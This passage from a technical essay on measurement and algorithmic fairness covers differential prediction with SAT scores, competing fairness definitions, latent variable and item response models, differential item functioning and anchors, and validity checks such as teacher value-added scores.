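
Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂G + β₃(X × G) + e,

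where G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, one line serves both groups. A nonzero β₂ means that the lines differ in height, as they do above. A nonzero β₃ means that they differ in slope, which noise also produces if it is larger in one group, because each group's slope is b times its own reliability.

Aguinis and colleagues report that most earlier studies found small differences on average, with tests overpredicting the grades of Black and Hispanic students and underpredicting those of women. Their own analysis covered 176 US colleges between 2006 and 2008, with roughly 478,000 students in the comparison of women and men. The differences varied between samples even after they allowed for sample size, range restriction and other statistical artifacts, so an average across colleges is a weak guide to any particular college.

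Friedman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on students who entered several highly selective colleges between 2017 and 2023. At an SAT score of 1400, with controls for background, students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups earned first-year grade averages 0.11 points below those of other students. For students from disadvantaged high schools the gap was 0.03, which is within the margin of error. The slopes were almost the same in every comparison. The researchers conclude that the scores are not biased against less advantaged students. If wealthier applicants had inflated their scores with coaching, disadvantaged students with the same scores should have done better in college, but they did not.

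Random error in the usual sense is too small to account for the 0.11. In their data, 100 more SAT points go with a first-year average about 0.10 higher. With a reliability of 0.9 and a gap of 100 points between the groups' average scores, the formula above gives a difference of 0.10 × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.01, a tenth of what they found. If half the variance in SAT scores had nothing to do with preparation, the same calculation would give 0.10. That would be a failure of validity more than of repeatability, and the regression cannot separate the two.

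Other explanations for overprediction lie outside the test. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024) point out in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* that most studies do not separate differences between students from differences between schools. Black and Hispanic students may earn lower grades than predicted partly because they attended high schools whose graduates, of any race, do worse in college than their scores suggest. College grades may also understate students' preparation, since long working hours or harder courses can lower them. If grades understated the preparation of underrepresented students by more than 0.11, the SAT would understate it too, even though a comparison of grades would still show overprediction.

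### Two definitions of a fair test

Under Cleary's definition, a test is fair if a common prediction line does not consistently overpredict or underpredict outcomes for either group. In 1971, the psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed instead that selection is fair if the number admitted from each group is proportional to the number who would succeed. In the notation of fairness metrics, P(Ŷ = 1)/P(Y = 1) must be equal across groups.

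In an invented example, test scores average 500 in group 1 and 400 in group 2, with a standard deviation of 100 in each. Scores correlate 0.5 with grades in both groups, grades have the same spread in both, and the same regression line predicts grades from scores in both. Because the correlation is 0.5, the gap of one standard deviation in average scores corresponds to a gap of half a standard deviation in average grades. The college counts a student as successful if their grades reach the group 1 average, and it admits everyone who scores at least 500.

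| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 50% | 31% |
| Admitted | 50% | 16% |
| Admitted for each success | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Cleary's condition holds here and Thorndike's fails badly. To satisfy Thorndike's condition, the college would have to lower the cutoff for group 2 to 450. It would then admit members of group 2 whose expected grades are lower than those of some people it rejects from group 1.

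Which definition seems right depends on who should be disadvantaged by a weak test. Cleary's disadvantages the able members of the lower-scoring group, who don't get the chance to outperform their scores, while Thorndike's disadvantages applicants from the other group who are rejected despite having better predictions. The two definitions would differ less with a stronger test. Both also take grades as the measure of success, so neither protects a group whose grades understate its ability.

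### When one group's scores are noisier

So far both groups have had the same reliability. Now suppose ability has the same distribution in both groups, with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, but the typical error is 30 points in group 1 and 60 in group 2. The college wants applicants whose ability is at least 650.

It could admit everyone whose raw score is 650 or more. The standard deviation of raw scores is √(100² + 30²) = 104 in group 1 and √(100² + 60²) = 117 in group 2. Group 2's noisier scores spread more widely, so more of them are above the cutoff.

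The alternative is to apply the cutoff to Kelley estimates. The reliability ρ is 0.92 in group 1 and 0.74 in group 2, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100√ρ, which is 96 in group 1 and 86 in group 2. Fewer members of group 2 therefore reach 650.

| | Group 1 (error 30) | Group 2 (error 60) |
|---|---|---|
| True ability of 650 or more | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Selected by raw score | 7.5% | 9.9% |
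| Selected by Kelley estimate | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Chance of selection with true ability of 700, raw score | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of selection with true ability of 700, Kelley estimate | 89% | 47% |
| Chance of selection with true ability of 600, raw score | 5% | 20% |

Although the groups have identical ability, someone auditing selection rates would conclude that raw scores favor group 2 and Kelley estimates favor group 1. Under both methods, a very able member of group 2 is less likely to be admitted than an equally able member of group 1. The selection rates on raw scores obscure this because the college admits more people from group 2 whose ability is below 650. The pattern in selection rates depends on the college being selective. With a cutoff below the average, the noisier group would have the lower selection rate on raw scores and the higher one on Kelley estimates.

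Economists know the second method as statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps described it in 1972 for an employer who cannot see how productive a job applicant will be and combines a noisy test score with the average of the applicant's group. Such an employer can treat equally productive applicants differently without disliking either group. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain objected in 1977 that if employers pay each worker their expected productivity, two groups with the same average productivity earn the same on average. This is because a group's Kelley estimates average out to the group's own mean, however noisy the test. The group with the noisier test loses overall only if some other factor is present, and Aigner and Cain suggested employers' dislike of risk. A cutoff has the same effect, because an applicant whose estimate falls just below it gets nothing.

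Later work has applied Phelps's model to admissions. According to Garg and colleagues, Emelianov and colleagues studied a school that admits the applicants with the highest scores without allowing for unequal noise, as in the raw-score rows of the table. Garg and colleagues study a school that does allow for it and sees several pieces of evidence about each applicant. They assume that both groups have the same distribution of ability, an assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal" and that no test score can confirm.

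### What happens when a college drops the test

With several pieces of evidence, what counts is their total precision. Each has a precision of 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, and precisions add up. If P is the total for a group and 100 is again the standard deviation of ability, the combined reliability is

ρ = P / (1/100² + P).

In this model, the rest of the application matters as much as the test's own flaws, which are what critics usually look at. Suppose grades, letters and essays together have a typical error of 60 points for group 1, whose schools the college knows well, and 120 points for group 2. The test has a typical error of 50 points for both groups. The groups are the same size, and the college has places for a tenth of the two combined.

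| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability with the test | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Reliability without it | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Share of places with the test | 52% | 48% |
| Share of places without it | 66% | 34% |

When the college drops the test, group 2 loses about three in ten of its places, because the college had little other information about which applicants in that group were most able. Garg and colleagues prove that the average ability of admitted students also falls in both groups, as long as everyone could have taken the test. If the test were the noisiest part of group 2's applications, dropping it could instead raise the group's share of places.

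The result can reverse when some people never take the test. In the example, if only a fraction γ of group 2 takes it, regardless of ability, the requirement excludes the rest. When γ is below about 0.54, group 2 gets more places without the test. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. They also cite an earlier estimate that for every ten poor students with college-ready scores, another five would have reached that level but took neither the SAT nor the ACT, the main alternative. That puts γ near two thirds among those students. Since this is above 0.54, the college in this invented example should keep the test, but with slightly different errors it should not.

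Testing requirements also affect which students take the test. In the model, when a top college requires the test and a less preferred one does not, some middling applicants skip it and settle for the second college, while stronger and weaker applicants take it. In simulations using records from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved both diversity and average ability in some settings and worsened both in others.

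Unlike the college in the model, real colleges often cannot correct for a difference in average error between groups. When they cannot, removing a test on which a group scores lower can raise that group's share for a much simpler reason, which is that the lower scores no longer count.

Unequal access can also distort the scores of those who do take the test. *Best vs. All* (2021) examines applicants when only some can afford to retake a test and choose which scores to report. Under classical test theory, if the typical error is 30 points, the better of two sittings exceeds the true score by 17 points on average, and the best of three by 25. The errors would cancel out if scores were averaged, but reporting only the highest score consistently favours applicants who can pay for another attempt.

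### The return of admissions tests

Most selective US colleges made test scores optional in 2020, when the pandemic closed test centers. Many have since reinstated the requirement. *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID* (Leton, 2026) reports that Columbia made its decision in June 2026, the last of the eight Ivy League universities to do so, after a faculty review found the scores useful for predicting success. Notre Dame followed in September, for students entering in 2028, according to *Notre Dame to reinstate standardized testing requirement for fall 2028 applicants* (Notre Dame News, 2026).

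One argument for requiring test scores is that making them optional can hurt the applicants it is meant to help. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, studied one elite college that considers scores in light of an applicant's background. High-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds too often withheld scores that would have raised their chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2%. Kelley's formula points to a likely reason: without a score, the college relies on weaker evidence and on the average of the applicants who don't report one. That average is low for a highly selective college, since Friedman and colleagues found that students admitted without scores earned the same first-year grades as students with an SAT score of about 1290.

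The University of California stopped considering test scores altogether in 2021, and its Academic Senate is due to recommend by June 2027 whether to bring them back. More than 2,000 of its faculty have asked for tests in science and engineering admissions because they find new students unprepared in mathematics. The university's own evidence is mixed. Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026) reports that between 2019 and 2025 the share of admitted students from underrepresented minorities rose from 22% to 26% at UCLA and from 20% to 26% at Berkeley. Administrators told the regents that retention and graduation at UCLA had also risen, according to Daily Bruin's *UC Regents discuss standardized testing amid calls to reinstate requirements* (2026). These trends don't isolate the effect of dropping the test, because the pandemic disrupted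 schooling and grading in the same years.

At the November 2026 meeting, two economists gave the regents opposite advice. Jesse Rothstein of Berkeley argued that the SAT "derives its predictive power by measuring student background" and that high school grades are fairer. John Friedman, whose study of highly selective colleges is described above, answered that gaps in scores reflect unequal schools and other unequal conditions rather than bias in the test.

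Friedman and Rothstein are partly using the word "bias" for different things. *Exploring the Various Interpretations of "Test Bias"* (Warne, Yoon and Price, 2014) distinguishes five meanings, including a difference in average scores, a difference in how well scores predict, questions that work differently by group, and unequal consequences. Friedman's evidence concerns prediction. Rothstein objects to what the predictions are based on, and showing that they are accurate does not address that objection.

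Friedman and colleagues' figures allow a partial check of Rothstein's claim about background. When the regression includes high school grades, an SAT score 100 points higher predicts a first-year average 0.17 higher. Adding controls for race, sex, income, type of school and admissions category cuts this by more than a third, to 0.105, but cuts the figure for high school grades by only 8%. So a good deal of the SAT's predictive power at these colleges overlaps with background, much more than for high school grades. But nearly two thirds of the SAT's predictive power remains among students with similar backgrounds, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Rothstein's claim.

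Those figures may not apply to California. Tests seem to predict better at the most selective colleges, perhaps because so many applicants there have nearly perfect school grades, and an earlier study of the University of California found that school grades predicted better than tests. The university's task force reported in 2020 that scores predicted better for underrepresented groups than for others. If that still holds, noise is a reason to restore a test, but whether access is also a reason depends on who would take it.

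The Academic Senate is also considering the Smarter Balanced assessment, which every public school pupil in California already takes in 11th grade. Using it would remove most of the access problem for those pupils at no extra cost. Applicants from private schools and other states would still need another test, and the university would have to work out how the two compare.

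## Estimating a construct from several indicators

Averaging two sittings of a test reduces random error, but any flaw that both sittings share stays in the average. Combining different kinds of evidence can reduce such flaws too. School grades, a test score and an interview rating all depend on an applicant's ability, and each also depends on things that do not affect the other two. What the three have in common is therefore a better guide to ability than any one of them. Latent variable models use this shared variation to estimate ability. With further assumptions, they can also identify which indicator relates to ability differently in one group.

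### The one-factor model

For continuous indicators, the standard model has one equation per indicator:

X_j = τ_j + λ_j θ + ε_j.

Here θ is the latent variable, which stands for the construct. The intercept τ_j is the average score on indicator j among people with θ = 0. The loading λ_j is how much the indicator rises when θ rises by one unit. The term ε_j covers everything else that affects the indicator. The model assumes that these terms are unrelated across indicators, so among people with the same θ, a high score on one indicator doesn't help predict the others. This assumption would fail if an interviewer had read the applicant's grades beforehand.

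Nobody observes θ, but the loadings determine how strongly the indicators correlate. If θ and the indicators are all in standard deviations, the correlation between indicators j and k is λ_jλ_k. Suppose grades correlate 0.56 with the test and 0.48 with the interview, and the test correlates 0.42 with the interview. Then

λ²_grades = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64,

so the loading is 0.8 for grades. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the test and 0.6 for the interview. Two indicators would not be enough, because many pairs of loadings produce the same single correlation. Four indicators have six correlations and only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit, which makes it possible to test.

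The loadings also determine how much weight each indicator deserves. In this example the best estimate of an applicant's ability is

θ̂ = 0.52 × grades + 0.32 × test + 0.22 × interview.

An applicant who is one standard deviation above average in grades, half a standard deviation above average on the test and average in the interview gets an estimate of 0.68. This estimate uses Kelley's formula, extended to several indicators. The combination has a reliability of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for grades alone.

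The data do not fix the scale of θ. If the analyst doubles every value of θ and halves every loading, the model predicts the same scores. Analysts usually set the average of θ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. When there are two groups, they do this only for the reference group. They must estimate the other group's average from the data, which requires an assumption about which indicators work the same way in both groups.

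### Item response models

Exam questions are usually marked right or wrong, and a straight line is a poor model of a probability. The two-parameter item response model uses an S-shaped curve instead:

P(X_j = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_j))).

The difficulty b_j is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a_j is how steeply that chance rises around that point. For a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, a person of average ability (θ = 0) has a 27% chance of answering correctly and a person at θ = 2 has a 73% chance. If the discrimination is 2 instead, the chances are 12% and 88%, so the question separates the two people better.

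*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) writes the same model with a_jθ + d_j in the exponent, where b_j = −d_j/a_j. The discrimination a_j then acts as a loading and d_j as an intercept. The scale of θ again needs a convention, usually a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference group.

### Measurement invariance

A comparison of groups makes sense only if the indicators measure the same thing in the same way in each. The psychometrician William Meredith gave the formal condition in 1993. If F is the distribution of scores, then

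F(X | θ, A) = F(X | θ).

Once θ is known, group membership gives no further information about a person's scores. The condition allows the groups to have different average scores, as long as the whole difference comes from θ. Analysts test it in steps, each of which adds a requirement.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators depend on which latent variable | Using the same model in each group |
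| Metric | Loadings as well | Comparing how strongly θ relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Comparing the groups' averages on θ |

Meredith's full condition also requires the errors to have the same distribution in each group.

Similar average scores do not establish even the configural level. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) discusses studies that give human personality tests to AI language models and find average scores close to human ones. Many of these tests include reverse-worded questions, where agreeing lowers the score. A model that gives the same answer to every question can therefore score near the middle of the scale, where human averages often lie, even though its answers don't follow the human pattern.

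Analysts fit the three models in order and check how much worse the fit becomes. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) reports such a test for six items measuring identity and self-efficacy, answered by 4,649 boys and 4,842 girls. Requiring equal loadings raised the chi-squared measure of misfit by only 13.5, but then requiring equal intercepts raised it by another 146, far more than chance would produce. However, the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, fell only from 0.992 to 0.988, which is within the 0.01 drop that a common rule of thumb allows.

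By that rule, the girls' averages can be compared with the boys', and in the model they are 0.18 and 0.23 standard deviations lower. These gaps are small enough that modest differences in intercepts could account for much of them, and the rule does not depend on the size of the gap. For a fairness analysis, it is safer to free the doubtful intercepts and see whether the gap changes.

### When an unequal intercept looks like a difference in ability

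Suppose applicants take tests in maths, reading and essay writing. Each test has an average of 50 in group 1 and a loading of 10, so a one standard deviation increase in ability raises the expected score by 10 points. Ability has the same distribution in both groups. But many members of group 2 are writing in a second language, and markers deduct an average of 6 points from the group's essays for errors unrelated to the ability the college wants. Group 2 therefore averages 50 in maths, 50 in reading and 44 in essay writing.

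What the college concludes depends on which intercepts it assumes to be equal.

| Tests assumed to be fair | Estimated ability of group 2, relative to group 1 | Implied error in the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.2 standard deviations lower | None allowed |
| Maths and reading | Equal | Essay understates group 2 by 6 points |
| Essay | 0.6 standard deviations lower | Maths and reading overstate group 2 by 6 points each |

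If the college assumes that all three tests are fair, it finds a gap in ability that does not exist. If it then admitted everyone whose estimated ability is more than one standard deviation above group 1's average, it would, ignoring random error, take 15.9% of group 1 and 11.5% of group 2. A careful analyst would see from the model's poor fit that something is wrong, but could not tell from it which test is unfair, because the other two rows of the table reproduce the averages exactly.

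### Biased questions and the need for anchors

Test developers check individual questions, or items, for the same problem. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. DIF is uniform if the difference in log-odds is the same at every level of ability, as with an unequal intercept, and non-uniform if it varies with ability, as with an unequal loading.

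A group that gets a question right less often may have lower average ability, so the comparison has to be between people of equal ability. The older methods match people on their total score. One index calculates how many members of group 2 would have answered correctly if they had matched group 1's rate at each total score, and compares that number with how many did. Item response methods match on θ. The total score and θ both come from the test itself, so the analyst has to rely on some of its questions, called anchors, being fair.

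Wallin and Huang illustrate the effect of a bad anchor with a five-question example. Three questions are fair, and the other two are easier for group 2 than for equally able members of group 1, by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. (An advantage of 0.8 raises a 50% chance of a correct answer to 69%.) The analyst then chooses the fifth question as the anchor.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Group 2's average ability |
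|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual advantage to group 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | μ |
| Estimate with Q5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | μ + 0.8 |

The three fair questions now seem biased against group 2, and the group seems more able than it is. Both rows predict exactly the same answers, so a larger sample would not help choose between them.

Some comparisons do not depend on the anchor. In both rows, the fifth question favors group 2 by 0.2 more than the fourth does. Verstralen (2010) argues in *A different view on DIF* that DIF in difficulty can only be meaningfully defined as a change in the difficulty of questions relative to each other. Relative difficulty is not enough to assess fairness, though, because it shows that two questions give different results for group 2 but not which of them is wrong.

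If no question is known to be fair, the analyst can assume that most are. One method chooses the estimates that minimize the sum of the absolute biases. With uniform DIF and equally discriminating questions, this sets the median bias to zero. In the example, three of the five questions are fair, so the true median bias is zero and the method recovers the correct result. The analyst could not have checked from the answers whether those three questions were fair.

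### The dispute over SAT verbal questions

The best-known argument about DIF concerns the SAT. *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias* (Freedle, 2003) compared Black and white students with equal total scores on the verbal section. Black students did slightly worse on the easy questions and slightly better on the hard ones. Freedle, who had worked at the SAT's developer, the Educational Testing Service, suggested a cultural reason. In his view, easy questions use everyday words, whose meanings vary between communities, whereas hard questions use words that students learn at school.

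Freedle proposed giving colleges an additional score for minority students based on the harder half of the questions. Freedle expected it to raise some students' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points and cut the average gap between white and minority students by a third (Santelices and Wilson, 2015, *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits*).

Critics made three main objections. Freedle's data were older than the review process that ETS adopted in 1980 to remove insensitive questions. Guessing could also produce the pattern, since students who guess on the hardest questions do about equally well whatever their ability. The most damaging objection, explained in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* (Dorans, 2010), was that Freedle calculated the share of correct answers only among students who attempted a question. If 40% of a group answer a late question correctly and half never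 reach it, this method gives 80%. Including all students greatly reduced the benefit of the proposed score.

*Unfair Treatment?* (Santelices and Wilson, 2010) corrected some of these faults and repeated the analysis on newer tests. It again found that verbal questions functioned differently for Black and white students. According to Inside Higher Ed, it found no such pattern for Latino students, and neither study found one in mathematics.

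Dorans, who worked at ETS, replied that their samples were too small. Two groups of Californian students had taken the same questions from 1999 in different orders, yet the correlation between DIF and the share of correct answers was −0.41 in one group and −0.14 in the other. Dorans calculated a correlation of −0.18 in the complete national data, which covered 28,753 Black and 227,931 white students. The largest disadvantage to Black students on any of the 78 questions was 9 percentage points, and the largest advantage was 6. Ten questions with a disadvantage of 10 percentage points each would reduce a student's number of correct answers by one on average.

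The pattern exists, as Dorans accepts, but it is small. Santelices and Wilson later tested the proposed score on Californian students and found that it was not significantly better than the ordinary SAT score at predicting college results or helping minority students gain admission.

The dispute leaves open whether the verbal section as a whole understated Black students' ability. In Dorans's data, DIF averaged 0.00 across the 78 questions. Matching on the total score produces an average near zero, because a disadvantage on some questions has to be offset by an advantage on others. If every question had disadvantaged Black students equally, their total scores would have fallen too, and the analysis would have matched them with less able white students. Dorans makes the related point that DIF is the wrong tool for judging how colleges use the scores.

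### Health as a latent variable

Obermeyer and colleagues responded to the bias in medical costs by looking for a better proxy for health need. Boeschoten and colleagues instead used the data Obermeyer's team had released to model health as a latent variable with eight indicators: the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure, blood sugar, anaemia, kidney function, cholesterol, total cost and avoidable cost.

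They first built a stand-in for the commercial algorithm, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.82. They then tried to make cost predictions fair by including race when fitting the model but treating every patient as the same race when predicting, so that patients who differed only in race got the same score. At equal scores, Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients, and the gap was only slightly smaller than before.

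The researchers then applied the same correction to a model that predicted latent health instead of cost. This time the gap in chronic conditions almost closed. The paper's abstract describes the unfairness as removed, but the body more cautiously describes it as minimised.

This is good evidence that combining indicators works better than correcting a single bad one. But the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight indicators, so a score trained on all eight was bound to track it better than a score trained on cost. A stricter test would have used a measure of health not used to train the model.

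Boeschoten and colleagues also let the indicators differ by race among equally healthy patients. They estimated that white patients cost 21.9% more than equally healthy Black patients (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). They also found strong differential item functioning (DIF) in the number of chronic conditions, but little in avoidable cost or kidney function. The directions of these differences are uncertain because the text and the caption of the results table give opposite meanings to a positive number. Allowing for these differences did not make the predicted scores fairer.

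The estimates also depend on anchors, the indicators assumed to be unbiased. The indicators seem to have been tested one at a time, with the other seven as anchors each time. Those assumptions contradict each other, since most of the eight turned out to differ by race. The 21.9% therefore compares cost with the other indicators taken together, and it would change if those indicators all understated one group's illness.

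### Preserving or equalising group differences

An analyst who builds a latent variable for two groups has to decide how much of the difference between their averages to keep. Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, compare two extremes. One model uses the same intercepts and loadings for everyone, so group differences in the indicators pass into the latent scores. The other fits each group separately and puts each on its own scale, so both groups have the same average.

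In the simulations, a latent cost variable helped to predict latent health, and costs differed between the groups. Risk scores had much the same meaning in both groups when models preserved this difference. When models equalised costs, the same score corresponded to different levels of health in each group, and this mismatch grew with the difference in costs. When the disadvantaged group made up about 15% of the sample, prediction error increased more for its members than for the other group.

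Kraus and Kern then used the health data, with a latent health target that excluded cost. With the shared model, Black and white patients at the same risk score had similar numbers of chronic conditions, cholesterol and kidney function, but Black patients had higher blood sugar and blood pressure, and white patients had more anaemia. Equalising the latent costs used as a predictor made almost no difference here. The mean squared error for Black patients was 1.005 with the shared model and 1.008 with the separate ones. For white patients it was about 0.575 with either, so predictions were much less accurate for Black patients.

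The simulations favor preserving differences because Kraus and Kern generated data in which the groups' costs really differed and affected health, so a model that erased the difference lost useful information. If they had generated equal costs and then added a recording error for one group, equalizing would have been the right correction. As a compromise, the analyst can share the parameters of trusted indicators across groups and estimate the rest separately for each group.

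Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, make a case for equalising that does not depend on recording errors. They call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

U stands for the person's unobserved background characteristics, and the subscript A←a′ means that the analyst changes the group to a′ in a causal model and updates everything the change affects. The analyst first estimates U from what is known about the person, then changes A and computes the new prediction. Any prediction that uses only variables unaffected by A passes automatically.

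Kusner and colleagues assumed that law students' college grades, law school admission test scores and first-year law grades all depend on a latent "knowledge" variable, as well as on race and sex. Knowledge does not depend on race or sex in the model, so a prediction based on knowledge alone is fair by their definition. In measurement terms, each indicator's intercept differs by group, while the average of the latent variable is the same for all groups.

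This assumption can change which applicant ranks higher. The two applicants in the earlier example both scored 600, the first from a group averaging 500 and the second from a group averaging 450. With a reliability of 0.9, Kelley's formula, which treats the difference between the groups as real, gives estimates of 590 and 585. If the analyst instead assumes that the groups have equal knowledge, only each applicant's distance from their own group's average counts. The first applicant is then 0.9 × 100 = 90 points above average and the second is 0.9 × 150 = 135 points above, which puts the second applicant 45 points ahead instead of 5 points behind.

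Kusner and colleagues do not have to claim that the groups arrive at law school equally prepared. If race affects preparation, for example through worse schools, a fair prediction under their definition should exclude that effect. A law school that wants to know who needs extra teaching in the first term would have to include it.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) used records of more than 21,000 students at 163 US law schools to predict standardised first-year averages for Black and white students. Predictions based only on estimated knowledge were slightly less accurate than those of another fairness method, with a typical error of 1.086 compared with 1.052, but they left smaller differences between Black and white students with the same estimated knowledge. The paper also warns that if the estimate of knowledge remains tied to race, bias can persist even when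 the statistics look fair.

### Labels from human raters

Ratings by people need a slightly different model. When several annotators label the same comment as toxic or harmless, each annotator acts as an indicator. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* divides the error in a label into three parts: the difficulty of the case, the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as strictness, and passing conditions such as tiredness. It then adds a fourth source of variation, which need not be error at all. Annotators may consistently interpret the same case in different ways. In the paper's notation,

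μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij,

where μ_j is the shared meaning of case j and δ_ij is annotator i's departure from it.

The test of the framework used 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had labeled each pair according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and the reasons given for them, without knowing whose they were. This review made it possible to define an error in two ways.

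Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error when an error was defined as a label that departed from the consensus. This figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous pairs. Ambiguity lowered the odds of an error by about a third when an error was defined as a label that the annotator later rejected. Annotators stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences even when others disagreed. Some annotators also accepted each other's labels more often than expected from their general strictness.

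The paper concludes that individual interpretations describe this task better than a single truth does. The evidence is thin, with only four annotators, and the paper acknowledges that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut. The distinction still matters for fairness, because if a minority of annotators read a dialect correctly and the majority find it rude, using the majority's label treats δ_ij as the truth. If all the annotators find the dialect rude, there is no disagreement to analyse.

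### Bias that every indicator shares

The same problem affects every model in this section. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) states it exactly. Let β be the difference between the groups' averages on the latent variable, and let γ_j be the bias in question j. For any number c, the data look the same if

β becomes β + c and every γ_j becomes γ_j − a_j c.

A lower average with fair questions is therefore equivalent to an equal average with questions that are all biased, in proportion to their discrimination.

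The three admissions tests show how the method can fail. Ability is again equal in the two groups, and each biased test understates group 2's ability by 6 points. The analyst has no known anchor, so she assumes that most tests are fair.

| Number of biased tests | Estimated ability of group 2, relative to group 1 | Test flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | None |
| 1 | Equal | The biased one |
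| 2 | 0.6 standard deviations lower | The fair one, as favoring group 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 standard deviations lower | None |

If one of the three tests is biased, the method works as intended. If two have the same bias, it wrongly flags the accurate one as biased. If all three do, the model fits perfectly and passes the checks for equal loadings and intercepts, but the estimated gap in ability is entirely false. Adding a fourth test with the same bias would make the result look more secure. If the biases were unequal, the analyst would detect the differences between them but not the bias common to all the tests.

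Software that estimates anchors from the data does not avoid this problem. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, warn that when DIF is widespread, their method may still identify only a few questions as biased, and that researchers should interpret such a result with caution. Audits of prediction errors have the same weakness. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts invariance tests to search for subgroups in which a model's predictions are consistently too high or too low, or unusually erratic. The method measures errors against recorded outcomes, so it cannot reveal a group whose outcomes are all recorded too low.

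Indicators that come from the same source may share a bias. In hospital records, costs, diagnoses and laboratory results all depend on a patient seeing a doctor, so a group that sees doctors less often can look healthier than it is on several indicators at once. Adding one indicator with a different source of error would help more than adding many billing codes. For example, a health system could examine a random sample of its members, whether or not they had sought care, and use the results as the anchor.

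## Checking whether a measure captures what is intended

A latent variable model can fit its data perfectly even when every indicator understates the construct for the same group, so a good fit does not show that a measure captures what is intended. Jacobs and Wallach draw eight further checks from psychology, education and political science. One tests reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give the same result, and the other seven test validity, which is whether the measure captures the construct.

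| Check | Question for an auditor |
|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the score stay the same if the construct has not changed? |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with validated measures of the same construct? |
| Discriminant validity | Is it related to other constructs only as much as it should be? |
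| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that are not part of the measure? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support what researchers already know about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? |

### Teacher value-added scores

Many US school districts rate teachers by the "value" they add to their pupils' test scores. In simplified form, the EVAAS model assumes that

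y = μ + Σ w_t τ_t + ε.

Here y is a pupil's test score and μ is the average for that subject, grade and year. The effect of teacher t on the pupil is τ_t, and w_t is the teacher's share of the pupil's teaching time. The sum covers current and earlier teachers. Suppose the average is 500, last year's teacher had an effect of +6, and two teachers with effects of +10 and −2 share the class equally this year. The pupil's expected score is 500 + 6 + 5 − 1 = 510.

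The equation has no term for poverty, illness or anything else outside school. The model assumes that the error ε averages zero, so if a problem at home or in the neighborhood lowers a whole class's scores, much of the loss will be attributed to the teachers.

Districts score teachers every year, which makes test-retest reliability easy to check. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York City middle school teacher with more than 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness is very unlikely to change that much in a year.

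One extreme case is limited evidence, though, because people notice and repeat extreme cases. Suppose the scores are percentile ranks of an underlying score that follows a bell curve. If the underlying score had a correlation of 0.9 between years, a change as large as Clifford's would almost never happen. With a correlation of 0.7, it would happen to about one teacher in 50,000. With 0.5, it would happen to about one in 1,000, so a big city would have several such teachers. Clifford's scores are good evidence that the measure is not highly reliable, but measuring its reliability requires the scores of all the teachers. Averaging three years of scores would raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.75, which still seems low for deciding who keeps a job.

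The same check can expose a design fault. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages they received in a monthly period that began on the date of their claim. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period, so the person would appear to earn £2,000 a month and receive too little benefit. Recalculating incomes with different start dates would have revealed the problem.

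Face validity is the weakest of the validity checks. A score that jumps from 6 to 96 fails it, but many bad measures pass because they look plausible, such as medical cost as a measure of health need.

To check content validity, an auditor asks three questions. The first is whether people agree on what the construct means. Jacobs and Wallach treat teacher effectiveness as relatively uncontested, but it seems more contested than that, since one parent may want high test scores and another a child who enjoys reading. The second is whether the measure includes the right information. Value-added models, for example, use only test scores. The third is whether the measure combines its information correctly. EVAAS, one such model, adds up teachers' effects, which would be wrong if, for example, a good teacher helps most when the previous one was bad.

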